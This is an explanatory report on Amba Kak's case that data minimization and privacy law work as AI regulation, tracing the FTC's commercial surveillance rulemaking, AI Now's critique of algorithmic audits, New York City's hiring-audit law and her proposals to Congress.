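# Amba Kak's case for data minimization and privacy law as AI regulation

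## Data minimization and the FTC's commercial surveillance rulemaking

Data minimization is the rule that a firm may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a legitimate purpose. The rule comes from privacy law and long predates the current AI industry. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies AI and concentrated power, argues that strict data minimization rules are also among the strongest tools a government has for regulating AI firms. The United States has no general federal law that imposes such rules. In August 2022, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened a proceeding that could have made data minimization binding on most of the American economy.

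Kak trained as a lawyer in India and advised the country's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, she helped develop positions on data privacy regulation, according to the FTC. She then directed global policy at AI Now. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, hired her as a senior adviser on AI. The appointment was announced on November 19, 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). Sarah Myers West, a colleague from AI Now, took the same role, and Kak has produced her later reports and testimony with West or on behalf of them both. The AI Now Institute says Kak's FTC term ended in 2022 but doesn't give the month, so it is unclear whether she was still there when the rulemaking opened. She returned to AI Now to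 help lead it.

### Notice and consent

Supporters offer data minimization as a replacement for notice and consent, the model under which most data practices are lawful if a company tells users about them and the users agree. The telling happens in a privacy policy. The agreeing happens when someone clicks a button, or simply goes on using the site. The FTC itself embraced this model for years, as Consumer Reports and EPIC (2022) recount in a joint paper. (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy and research group in Washington.)

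By August 2022 the agency had come to doubt notice and consent. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the notice that opened the proceeding, gives several reasons. People do not have time to read privacy policies (one estimate it cites is 76 working days for a year's worth), and many would not understand them if they did. They know little about data brokers, which trade in personal information behind the scenes. They also cannot easily refuse consent when they need a service for schoolwork or car insurance. Khan added in an accompanying statement that 81% of Americans in a Pew survey felt they had little or no control over what companies collect. The Commission wrote that, given the scale of all this, "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant."

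The law also gave companies a reason to write evasive privacy policies. In most of its privacy cases, the FTC alleged deception, which meant it had to prove that a company misled people. As Consumer Reports and EPIC point out, this makes it prudent for a company to write an evasive policy, with no promises it could break. They do not think better consent controls would fix this. Opt-in rules, which require permission for each extra use, lead companies to send people too many requests, as many websites did in response to European law. Under opt-out rules, people may have to refuse thousands of companies one at a time.

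Their polling evidence is less convincing. In a 2021 survey they cite, 86% of respondents agreed that selling or sharing information about people should be illegal "no matter what", yet 46% agreed that companies could sell data if they were transparent about it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32% agreed with both. The responses seem to show real dislike of the data trade but not settled support for a ban.

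### The three limits

Data minimization puts the burden on the company. It limits the collection of data, the purposes it is used for and its storage. *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), EPIC's comments to the FTC, illustrates all three limits with the example of someone asking a map app for directions to a restaurant.

Collection limitation restricts what the app may gather. It needs the phone's precise location during the trip, but not the contact list. Purpose limitation restricts what the company may do with the location data. Comparing it with nearby traffic to find a faster route is part of the job the user asked for, but passing it to an unrelated firm that builds profiles of people is not. Storage limitation restricts how long the company may keep the data. The app might reasonably store a few recent destinations so that it can suggest them again, but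 that does not justify keeping a record of the person's movements for years.

The rule is harder to apply to advertising. Baumohl and colleagues allow that the user may also expect to see ads for nearby businesses. The app does not need ads to give directions, so only the user's expectation justifies them, and expectations can change as a practice spreads. There is still a practical case for the looser standard, because a company can nearly always say that it needs the data for something. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, suggested in October 2022 that the agency was better placed to enforce consumers' reasonable expectations than to "police every claim of reasonable business necessity."

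European law already contains all three limits. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which a company processes them. The company must collect them for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. It may keep them in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for those purposes. The GDPR calls only the adequacy and necessity requirement "data minimisation", while American advocates tend to use the term for all three limits. Regulators have enforced the GDPR weakly, and its text also leaves companies some room because necessity depends on purposes the company itself specifies. Under the American proposals, it mostly depends on the service the user requested.

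### The unfairness power

In January 2022, Consumer Reports and EPIC argued that the FTC could impose such limits without a new statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair even if the company has been candid about it.

Congress requires the FTC to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. To write a general rule rather than bring single cases, the FTC must also follow a slow procedure known as Magnuson-Moss. It must define the practice specifically and have reason to believe the practice is prevalent, based on its own past orders or other evidence of a widespread pattern.

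If the agency wanted to ban the map company from selling location records, it could easily show that users can't avoid the harm, since they cannot see the sale. Substantial injury would be harder to show, because some people will suffer stalking or discrimination, but for most the harm is slight or invisible. Consumer Reports and EPIC answer that a small harm to a great many people counts as substantial, and that the FTC treated even the potential exposure of data as an injury in its case against the video-call company Zoom. That case settled, however, so it is weak evidence of what a court would accept. The agency would also have to weigh the harm against the benefits, and the company will say that the sale pays for a free app. Baumohl and colleagues reply that businesses could provide most of the convenience people enjoy online using only the data they need. The FTC notice also cites research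 suggesting that contextual ads, which are based on the page someone is reading rather than on a profile, may be as cost-effective as targeted ones.

Consumer Reports and EPIC cited as a precedent the Eyeglass Rule, which requires optometrists to give patients their prescriptions so that they can shop around. It shows that an unfairness rule need not involve deception, but it is much narrower than a rule for every company that holds personal data. Rossen (2022), in *Can the FTC Promulgate Effective Privacy Rules*, thought the unfairness test was a poor fit for privacy rules. The agency would have to "shoehorn every privacy issue" into the test, even though injuries from information can be quite subjective, and rulemaking would probably draw staff away from enforcement.

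The joint paper set out three possible rules. The FTC could prohibit, with limited exceptions, all secondary use of data, meaning use for anything other than the service for which people gave it. It could prohibit only particular secondary uses, such as behavioral advertising. Or it could give people a right to opt out, including through one universal setting. Consumer Reports and EPIC preferred the general prohibition. That rule would apply to a company that trained an AI model on its customers' data, unless the training was part of the service they had requested or fell under an exception.

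### The 2022 notice

The FTC released its advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR) on August 11, 2022, published it on August 22 and, after an extension, took comments until November 21, according to EPIC (2022). An ANPR is a preliminary step in which an agency asks questions without presenting a draft rule, and in this one the FTC asked 95. The subject was "commercial surveillance", which the FTC defined broadly enough to cover the collection, analysis, retention, transfer or monetization of consumer data and of information derived directly from it. The FTC included workers in its definition of "consumer".

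The FTC began the rulemaking partly because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can fine a first violation of a rule. Ordering a company to change its practices also does little for people whose data has already been stolen by hackers.

The FTC asked whether it should limit companies to the data they need for the specific service a consumer seeks or also allow compatible uses, and how it would determine which uses are compatible. It asked about fixed retention periods that would apply regardless of purpose, and about limits that would apply only to essential services, such as finance, healthcare and search. It also asked whether minimization or purpose limits would "unduly hamper" algorithmic decision-making and other learning-based techniques. Stanford scholars answered in Stanford HAI's *Response to FTC's Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on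 Commercial Surveillance* (2022) that such principles are not inherently barriers to innovation. The FTC also asked whether it could administer these limits at all, given how much less it knows than the companies do.

In a separate group of questions on automated decision-making, the FTC asked how common algorithmic error is in housing, credit and employment. It asked whether companies should have to certify that their systems are accurate, and against whose standards. It also asked whether it should forbid some systems outright, and whether the First Amendment would let it. The agency raised impact assessments and third-party audits as well. The notice therefore included both limits on data and checks on systems, without choosing between them. Khan leaned toward limits in her own statement, writing that procedural protections tend to sidestep the question of whether companies should be allowed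 to collect certain data in the first place.

### What the commenters wanted

Baumohl and colleagues at EPIC asked the FTC to declare it unfair to collect, use, retain or transfer personal data beyond what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the primary purpose of collection, consistent with what consumers expect. They also wanted companies to show that an automated decision-making system is effective, accurate and free from impermissible bias before using it, and they sought complete bans on emotion recognition and on facial recognition that searches for one face among many.

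In *Comments on Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, Brown, Crawford and colleagues (2022), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, proposed limiting companies to the data necessary for the purpose consumers had chosen. The strictest limits would apply to sensitive data such as health, finances and location. Companies could not collect such data unless strictly necessary, use it to target ads, or keep it once the purpose was fulfilled, and they generally could not put it to secondary uses. CDT also applied minimization to decisions, so that a lender or landlord, for example, could not use a system that relies on data about protected characteristics, such as race, if the data have no bearing on whether the applicant can meet the loan or lease obligations. It also wanted universal opt-out settings to complement these limits.

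In *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Regarding Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, the agency, which is the president's principal adviser on information policy, told the FTC to abandon notice and choice as the primary safeguard and to adopt minimization, purpose, retention and deletion requirements instead. NTIA still considered disclosures useful, mainly because watchdogs and regulators read them even when consumers do not. Its example of a purpose violation was a company that collects information for security and then uses it for advertising. The FTC had charged Twitter with doing this with phone numbers and email addresses six months earlier.

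Thirty-three state attorneys general also backed the effort, according to Foley Hoag's *Thirty-Three State Attorneys General Show Support for FTC's Proposed Crackdown*. The main legal objection came from TechFreedom, a think tank. Its president, Berin Szóka, argued in *FTC Should Focus on Discrete Privacy Issues, Avoid Legislating Major Questions* that courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides matters of vast economic significance, and that the general wording of Section 5 is not clear enough.

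### What became of the proceeding

The FTC never issued a final rule. After the comments closed, The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say* cited two people familiar with the agency's plans who expected a proposal centered on data security and data minimization. Khan had said she would reconsider the effort if Congress passed a strong privacy law, which it did not. *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission*, a tally of FTC rules by the law firm Venable, lists this one as "Proposed", although the agency had got no further than its advance notice.

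After Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair in 2025, agency leaders moved away from novel theories under Section 5 and toward established statutes such as the children's privacy law, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, as National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says Congress set the agency up as "a cop on the beat" and not to make the rules. It mentions the commercial surveillance rule once, in a footnote, among rules that members of the public named when the White House budget office asked which regulations to rescind or replace. The proceeding looks dead in practice, but its legal status is unclear as of December 2026 because the statement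 does not announce a formal termination.

An FTC data minimization rule might not have survived in court anyway. Consumer Reports and EPIC had counted on courts to defer broadly to the agency's reading of its statute, but the Supreme Court ended the general doctrine behind that deference in June 2024. In February 2026 the FTC withdrew or rolled back three other recent rules that federal courts had struck down, including its ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts.

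The FTC can still impose data minimization on individual companies through orders that bind only them. As EPIC noted in *Data Minimization A Pillar of Data Security But More Than That Too*, the FTC's orders against the education company Chegg, the alcohol delivery service Drizly and the online merchandise seller CafePress all require it. Those orders followed data security failures.

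## The 2023 AI Now reports: why limits on data rather than disclosure and audits

On April 11, 2023, while the FTC's rulemaking was still open, the AI Now Institute published *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), a long report on the power of the largest technology companies. One chapter covers data minimization, and another covers algorithmic audits, which examine an automated system against some standard of performance or harm. Kak and Myers West wanted governments to adopt strict limits on data and to stop treating audits as the main answer to harmful AI.

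In the AI Now Institute's executive summary they connect the two chapters with a slogan: "Data policy is AI policy." AI consists of data, models and computing power, so a limit on data is also a limit on AI. It shrinks the advantage of the firms that know most about people, and it makes some products impossible to build. An employer that may not record workers' faces or voices to guess at their moods can't run a mood-scoring system on them, however well the software works. Privacy law had just been in the news for this reason, because Italy's regulator had used it to ban ChatGPT temporarily. (Kak and her co-author also mention that ChatGPT came out in the last month of their time at the FTC. Kak was therefore probably still there when the rulemaking opened in August 2022.)

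### Who has to prove what

The AI Now Institute's data minimization chapter proposes moving the burden of protecting personal data from users to firms, which would have to show that they respect all three limits. Elsewhere, the report compares this to the regulation of food, medicine and finance, where governments expect companies to show that they follow the rules.

Europe already had a data minimization rule, but AI Now concedes that it had achieved much less than it promised. Enforcement agencies had too much to do, and the words "necessary" and "proportionate" left companies a lot of room. It was unclear, for example, whether maximizing advertising revenue counts as a reasonable business purpose. If it does, it might justify almost unlimited collection, since one more fact about a person could always sharpen an ad slightly. Security raises a similar problem, because a company can say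 that old records may one day help it catch a fraudster. The chapter describes these questions as unresolved after "almost a decade of enforcement", but the GDPR had applied for just under five years.

The reports propose bright-line rules, which are flat prohibitions or requirements that leave little to case-by-case judgment. The broadest proposal they discuss would ban the use of personal data for targeted advertising. A narrower one would ban every secondary use of sensitive data, including advertising. Others would restrict biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, when it comes from children or is collected in workplaces, schools or hiring. The reports also call for restrictions on collecting data about emotions. Under a bright-line rule against face scans at work, a regulator would only have to establish that a warehouse scans its workers' faces, without deciding whether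 it needs the scans to time their breaks.

The advertising ban is also meant to cover first-party data, which a firm gathers directly from users of its own services. A few very large companies hold most of this data, so a rule aimed only at third-party tracking would preserve or even increase their advantage. Kak and her co-author expected Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan the company presented as a privacy measure, to have this effect.

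### Facial recognition in a Swedish school

The chapter offers one example of a general GDPR principle producing a firm prohibition. According to the chapter, Sweden's privacy regulator relied on collection limitation when it "outlawed" facial recognition in the country's schools. But the footnote cites EDPB's *Swedish DPA* (2021), a European Data Protection Board notice about a different case, in which police officers used the facial recognition service Clearview AI in breach of Sweden's Criminal Data Act. A later footnote in the chapter cites an article about the schools case.

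*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the decision by the regulator Datainspektionen, describes a three-week trial at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå. A camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared the images with stored pictures of their faces. The school board estimated that taking attendance by hand used ten minutes per lesson and that automating it would save 17,280 hours a year. To protect privacy, the board kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cabinet, obtained explicit consent from guardians, and let pupils decline to take part.

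Datainspektionen still held that the consent was invalid, because pupils depend on the school for their grades and student finance and cannot freely refuse. The school had a legal duty to record attendance, but no law allowed it to use sensitive data to do so. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and the regulator found none that did. It turned to the minimization principle in Article 5 only after these findings. The board argued that manual records contained errors and that facial recognition had worked best of the methods it tried. Datainspektionen answered that a school can check attendance in less intrusive ways, so facial recognition collected too much data and was disproportionate to its purpose.

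The board had also failed to carry out a proper impact assessment, a documented evaluation of the harm a system may do, ideally made before release. Its own risk review had concluded that it didn't need a special assessment. The regulator fined the board 200,000 kronor, when the maximum was 10 million, and warned it that continuing would probably break the law. An appeal failed in 2021. According to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), the court ruled that the school could not rely on consent because pupils had not given it voluntarily.

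The regulator penalized one board for one trial, on several grounds, and did not outlaw facial recognition in all Swedish schools. The case still supports a good part of the argument, because a data rule stopped an AI system without anyone having to measure its accuracy or bias, and the board had to justify itself. But the facts favored minimization, since Swedish law had fixed the purpose (attendance) and there was an obvious alternative (calling the register). An advertising company chooses its own purpose and may have no equally profitable way to achieve it with less data. The outcome also depended heavily on Article 9, which is already close to a bright-line rule, with a default prohibition and a list of exceptions.

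The Skellefteå fine is also minor. Enforcement Tracker's *School in Skellefteå* converts it to €18,630 and ranks it 1,123rd of 3,051 GDPR fines. European regulators have evidently issued plenty of penalties, but the number of fines is little evidence about minimization, since the tracker lists even this one under "insufficient legal basis".

### The case against audits

A company's own staff carry out first-party audits of its systems, paid contractors such as Deloitte or PwC carry out second-party audits, and journalists and academics with no contract carry out third-party audits. In its chapter on algorithmic accountability, the AI Now Institute credits third-party auditors with much of the public pressure on AI companies. Its examples include Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that scores criminal defendants.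 The institute criticizes policies that make audits, impact assessments and researchers' access to company data the primary protection for the public.

All of these measures are procedural: they require a firm to inspect, document or disclose something, while a substantive rule prohibits certain conduct. A company can complete every required step and go on selling the same product. Kak and her co-author quote a question from the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" An auditor might find that an emotion-recognition camera works equally well on men and women. That would not settle whether an employer should be reading its workers' emotions, and the two authors think it should not.

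Auditors also lack an agreed standard of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". That phrase could cover almost anything, so an auditor can focus on the issues that least threaten the company. Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods where the law specified none. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take a job like "auditing Facebook" because the harms were too diffuse to fit any template.

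Another reason is the industry's influence over the tests. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others had published their own audit tools, and in 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that it was too early for prescriptive regulation and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. Kak and her co-author fear that audits will displace stronger rules. Their best example is Washington State, where Microsoft backed a facial recognition law that prescribed audits and stakeholder engagement, while many advocates wanted to ban police use. But one state law is weak evidence for a general pattern. A few months before the reports, EPIC had asked the FTC in a single filing for strict data limits, proof that automated systems work, and bans on some of them.

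Bias testing is the most developed part of AI auditing, and Kak and her coauthor consider its failings the most glaring. It usually measures a system in lab-like conditions, away from the people who use it. In practice, a manager may defer to the system's score or use it to avoid responsibility for a discriminatory decision. Many researchers therefore want affected communities to take part in audits. Kak and her coauthor agree that context matters, but object that the people with the fewest resources would be checking systems for some of the richest companies in the world.

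The reports make a similar argument about data access. They support giving researchers access to platform data and legal protection when they scrape it from websites, but warn that a law relying on access lets platforms control the research. A platform can define "researcher" narrowly, claim that a request isn't feasible, or insist on reviewing findings before publication. The EU's Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to have an academic affiliation, which may exclude journalists and campaigners. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on Facebook. Kak has since applied the same reasoning to AI safety. In September 2026 the AI Now Institute quoted her call for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job."

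### Which audits they would keep

Kak and her co-author do not want to abolish audits, and they praise narrow inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has broken a clearly stated rule. Their examples include the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms and the British privacy regulator's investigation of Clearview AI. In such cases, officials usually weighed the technical findings along with other evidence, such as testimony from executives. Kak and her co-author also see some use in the GDPR's impact assessments, because these leave a paper trail for regulators.

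They are more hopeful about "governance audits", an idea they take from a group of British regulators, in which a company would document how it designs, develops and manages its systems, and who oversees them. They argue that publishing this might do more good than another technical test, because companies are so secretive about the decisions people make behind an algorithm. They write in the executive summary that transparency measures would ideally sit alongside bright-line prohibitions. They object to giving transparency priority over those prohibitions. This seems reasonable, but it makes the case against audits weaker than some of the chapter's language suggests.

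### The reply from defenders of audits

Many supporters of audits share these worries. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn of superficial audits that make a company look responsible. They still welcome the growth of auditing as a "flexible co-regulatory solution" that can increase transparency and accountability while leaving room for innovation.

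A better argument for disclosure and audits than flexibility is that limits on data do not reach harms arising from data a firm really does need. An employer has to read résumés to hire anyone. If its screening software marks down women, the software may still comply with a minimization rule, and someone has to compare the results for men and women to discover the problem. Such tests need sensitive data themselves, which is a difficulty for strict minimization. Legislators also need evidence to decide where to draw bright lines, and outside audits have supplied a good deal of it. Where courts do not yet recognize an algorithmic harm, a legal duty to assess it can at least give people something to enforce.

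Putting the burden of proof on companies still requires testing. Medicine, one of the comparisons Kak and her co-author make, relies on extensive trials, but a regulator can refuse to approve a drug that fails them. This suggests that the trouble with many AI audits is more the lack of consequences than the testing itself.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a bias audit from the past year, public information about the audit, and notices to candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

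The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

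Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent over a year looking for these documents and found 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applications, and in some cases auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. It also lets them pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor gave passes even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

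In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and her co-authors worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*a* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the example above, if 20 applicants were of unknown sex and the rate for men stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. With these bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this makes the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

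Wright and colleagues (2024) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They argued in *Null Compliance* that a missing audit is weak evidence of a violation, because employers have so much say over whether their software falls within the legal definition.

The state comptroller then examined the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular difficulty spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.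 The city had received two complaints in two years. DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

This record matches much of what Kak and her co-author predicted in 2023. The rule was procedural, auditors had wide discretion, and outside researchers spent hundreds of hours finding out what employers had done. Defenders of audits and disclosure can fairly answer that New York wrote a weak law and hardly enforced it. Gerchick and her co-authors conclude that the audits were inadequate, but they offer ten recommendations for better laws, including a central public archive, standard formats and tests covering more groups. Illinois has added a substantive rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has both required notice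 and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Whether limits on data would work better

Kak and her co-author judge audits by how they have worked so far, but data minimization mostly by how a future version might work. In practice, European data minimization had the same vague standards and weak enforcement that they find in audits. If a better-drafted rule can fix these problems for minimization, one might fix them for audits too.

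Bright lines do improve on the first fault. "No face scans at work" is much clearer than "no disproportionate processing", and clearer than an instruction to look for systemic risks. The general minimization standard shows no sign of settling by itself. In December 2025, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership was still discussing how to interpret minimization for AI (CIPL 2025).

But a flat ban also needs definitions, and New York's experience shows that companies can exploit them. If the law bans "emotion recognition", a vendor may say that its product measures attention or fatigue. Exceptions cause disputes too. Legislators might want to let a hospital put a fingerprint lock on a drug cabinet, but if they allow biometric data where safety requires it, someone has to decide what safety requires. A flat ban probably reduces these disputes but doesn't end them.

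Limits on data do much less about weak enforcement. Data collection happens inside companies, where neither users nor regulators can easily see it. Sweden's regulator learned of both the school trial and the police use of Clearview AI from the news. Moving the burden of proof to the firm helps only once an investigation has begun. A ban on biometric data at work would therefore need inspectors with the power to enter a company and examine its systems. Kak and her co-author already favor this kind of audit, and a clear prohibition would give inspectors the standard that general algorithmic audits lack.

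## Kak's proposals to Congress and what lawmakers did

In October 2023, six months after the AI Now reports, Kak asked a House subcommittee for a federal privacy law with binding data minimization rules (*Safeguarding Data and Innovation*). She made the same request to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 (*The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*). She submitted both testimonies on behalf of herself and Sarah Myers West. They make the same argument, with whole paragraphs nearly identical, and she summed it up for the House as "data privacy regulation is AI regulation."

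### Governing AI through its inputs

Kak told both committees that AI is not so new that lawmakers must start from nothing. She breaks an AI system down into what it needs to run, namely data, computing power and labor, and looks for existing law that fits each. Competition law can stop a cloud company from using its dominance in computing to shut out rival AI developers. Copyright law can protect artists whose work goes into image generators, and privacy law can restrict the personal information that AI firms collect and keep. (She lists labor as an input but proposes no rule for it.)

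Kak argues that a wholly new framework "serves large industry players more than it does the rest of us." It takes years to write, and in the meantime the largest firms carry on as before and help decide what it will contain. This is plausible, but she gives no example in either testimony. She was also asking for a large new statute herself, since the United States had no general privacy law to build on. She would consider new AI rules once Congress had strengthened the older tools, so the dispute is mostly about what to do first.

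She also argues that data minimization improves security, because nobody can steal data that a firm never collected or has already deleted. Her example is the biometric records of Afghan citizens that the Taliban obtained. It illustrates the danger well, but a consumer privacy law would probably not have covered those records, which were in American-managed databases in Afghanistan.

### First-party data and competition

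Large AI models need a lot of computing power and data. Google, Microsoft and Amazon dominate the supply of computing power, and their services give them first-party data on an enormous number of people. A smaller developer has to buy or scrape data that Google can take from its own products. Kak argues that as models grow, these firms gain the most and everyone else ends up renting from them.

Kak told the Senate that "quality data is scarce," so the usual reply that data is abundant because anyone can scrape the internet misses the point. She meant datasets that people have carefully curated or corrected, specialized records in fields such as finance and healthcare, and large collections that come with some assurance of accuracy and legitimacy. Good data can let a small model outperform a bigger one, so it partly substitutes for computing power. She also expected public data to lose value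 because developers had already used much of it, sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were restricting access, and large AI firms were paying publishers for content.

Purpose limitation would therefore serve competition as well as privacy. People use Gmail to send and receive mail, so under a strict rule Google could not use their messages to train a general-purpose model, and it would lose an advantage that no rival can match. Kak points to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which already bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent.

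Much of this argument concerns what the firms could do. Kak says Microsoft "can potentially" train on data from its business services, and that Google might use Gmail and Google Drive. She had firmer evidence that Meta and Google had changed their terms to allow AI training on user data. She also cited OpenAI, which had reportedly trained on YouTube videos, but this example partly undercuts her argument because OpenAI got the data without owning a video platform. The competition argument is strongest for data that outsiders cannot scrape, such as private mail and medical records. It also assumes that compliance costs would not burden small firms the most, which critics dispute.

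### Alexa, Clearview, ChatGPT and Recall

Kak's most useful precedent is the Alexa case. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department charged Amazon with keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' requests to delete them. Amazon settled for $25 million. Kak stresses that the government did not accept improving the Alexa algorithm as an excuse for keeping the recordings. She presents the case as an example of purpose limitation, but it is at least as much about data retention. It also relied heavily on the federal children's privacy law, which already limits how long companies may keep children's data. The case did not establish that Amazon must stop training on adults' recordings.

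Clearview AI claimed to have taken more than 10 billion faceprints from photos online. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect such data, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under it. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview may never again offer its face database to most businesses and other private actors. Kak acknowledges in a footnote that the settlement does not restrict police outside Illinois, and that police in Illinois could use the database after five years.

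The Illinois law is an odd precedent for someone who distrusts consent. It worked against Clearview because the company had no dealings with the people in the photos and could hardly ask them all for consent. But an employer that wants workers to clock in by fingerprint can give every new hire a consent form. Kak says consent at work is meaningless, so she would need a stronger rule than the Illinois one.

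Italy's privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over the mass collection and storage of personal data. Kak contrasts this with the United States, where agencies had no comparable law. The regulator acted quickly, but it lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI added disclosures and let users switch off training on their conversations. Those remedies look more like notice and an opt-out than data minimization. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The company said it would appeal, and ChatGPT stayed available in Italy.

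In these three cases a law changed what a company did, but Kak's claim about Microsoft's Recall is hypothetical. Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in 2024, takes continuous screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen on their computers. A security researcher soon found that malware could easily extract the whole record. In her oral statement, Kak told senators that a strong minimization mandate "would have nipped this in the bud." By then Microsoft had postponed Recall because of public criticism. It released the feature in 2025 with stronger security, and only for users who turn it on.

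Minimization alone probably would not have stopped Recall. The screenshots stay on the user's computer, so Microsoft may not be "collecting" them in the legal sense, and someone who turns on a tool for recording everything has also requested that record. The same difficulty arises with Thrive AI Health, a "hyper-personalized" health coach that Kak criticized for its plan to combine medical data with details of how people sleep, eat and exercise. Such a coach arguably needs the data. Limits based on necessity work well against the collection of extra data, but much less well against a service that is intrusive by design. Kak's other suggestion, that even a rudimentary impact assessment might have stopped Recall, is more convincing.

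### Why she asks for more than minimization

Kak also wanted the federal law to include data rights, impact assessments and a ban on discriminatory uses of data. Data rights let people see, correct, move and delete the information a firm holds about them. They also help people find out whether the firm is obeying the limits. In 2023, for example, Uber and Ola drivers won a case in an Amsterdam appeal court over automated hiring and firing, using their right under the GDPR to see their data.

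She also cites Walmart, which reported 55,351 requests under California law to stop selling personal information, 16,375 to see it and 2,542 to delete it. These numbers are small for a retailer of Walmart's size, which supports her view that individual rights can complement limits on firms but can't replace them.

The ban on discriminatory use would cover cases that data minimization doesn't, such as biased résumé screening. Kak expects such bias because models learn from records of past discrimination. But her evidence that screening software is common looks weak. She told the Senate that 42% of the 8,500 participants in an IBM survey already used AI to screen candidates, but the IBM announcement in her footnote is about business adoption of AI in general.

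Kak supports impact assessments despite AI Now's criticism of audits, but with conditions. Companies would have to assess a system before release and while it is in use, and not only on narrow technical measures or in laboratory conditions. Independent outsiders with enough money and legal protection would carry out the assessments, under scrutiny from regulators and the public. A company that failed to prevent or reduce the harms they found would face strict penalties, and it would have to abandon a system whose design made such harms inevitable, which New York's hiring law does not require.

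### Two federal bills and a Maryland law

In 2023 Kak cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) to the subcommittee as a model, calling it a "strong baseline standard." The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. One obstacle was that it would have overridden many state privacy laws, including much of California's. The bill had already expired in January 2023, so lawmakers would have had to reintroduce it.

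In April 2024, the Republican chair of the House committee and the Democratic chair of the Senate committee released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Kak praised it for letting people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and healthcare. She cited the April draft, but House sponsors had cut that right and the civil rights provisions from the version they released in June, a few weeks before she testified. The House committee canceled its vote on the bill, and APRA expired in January 2025.

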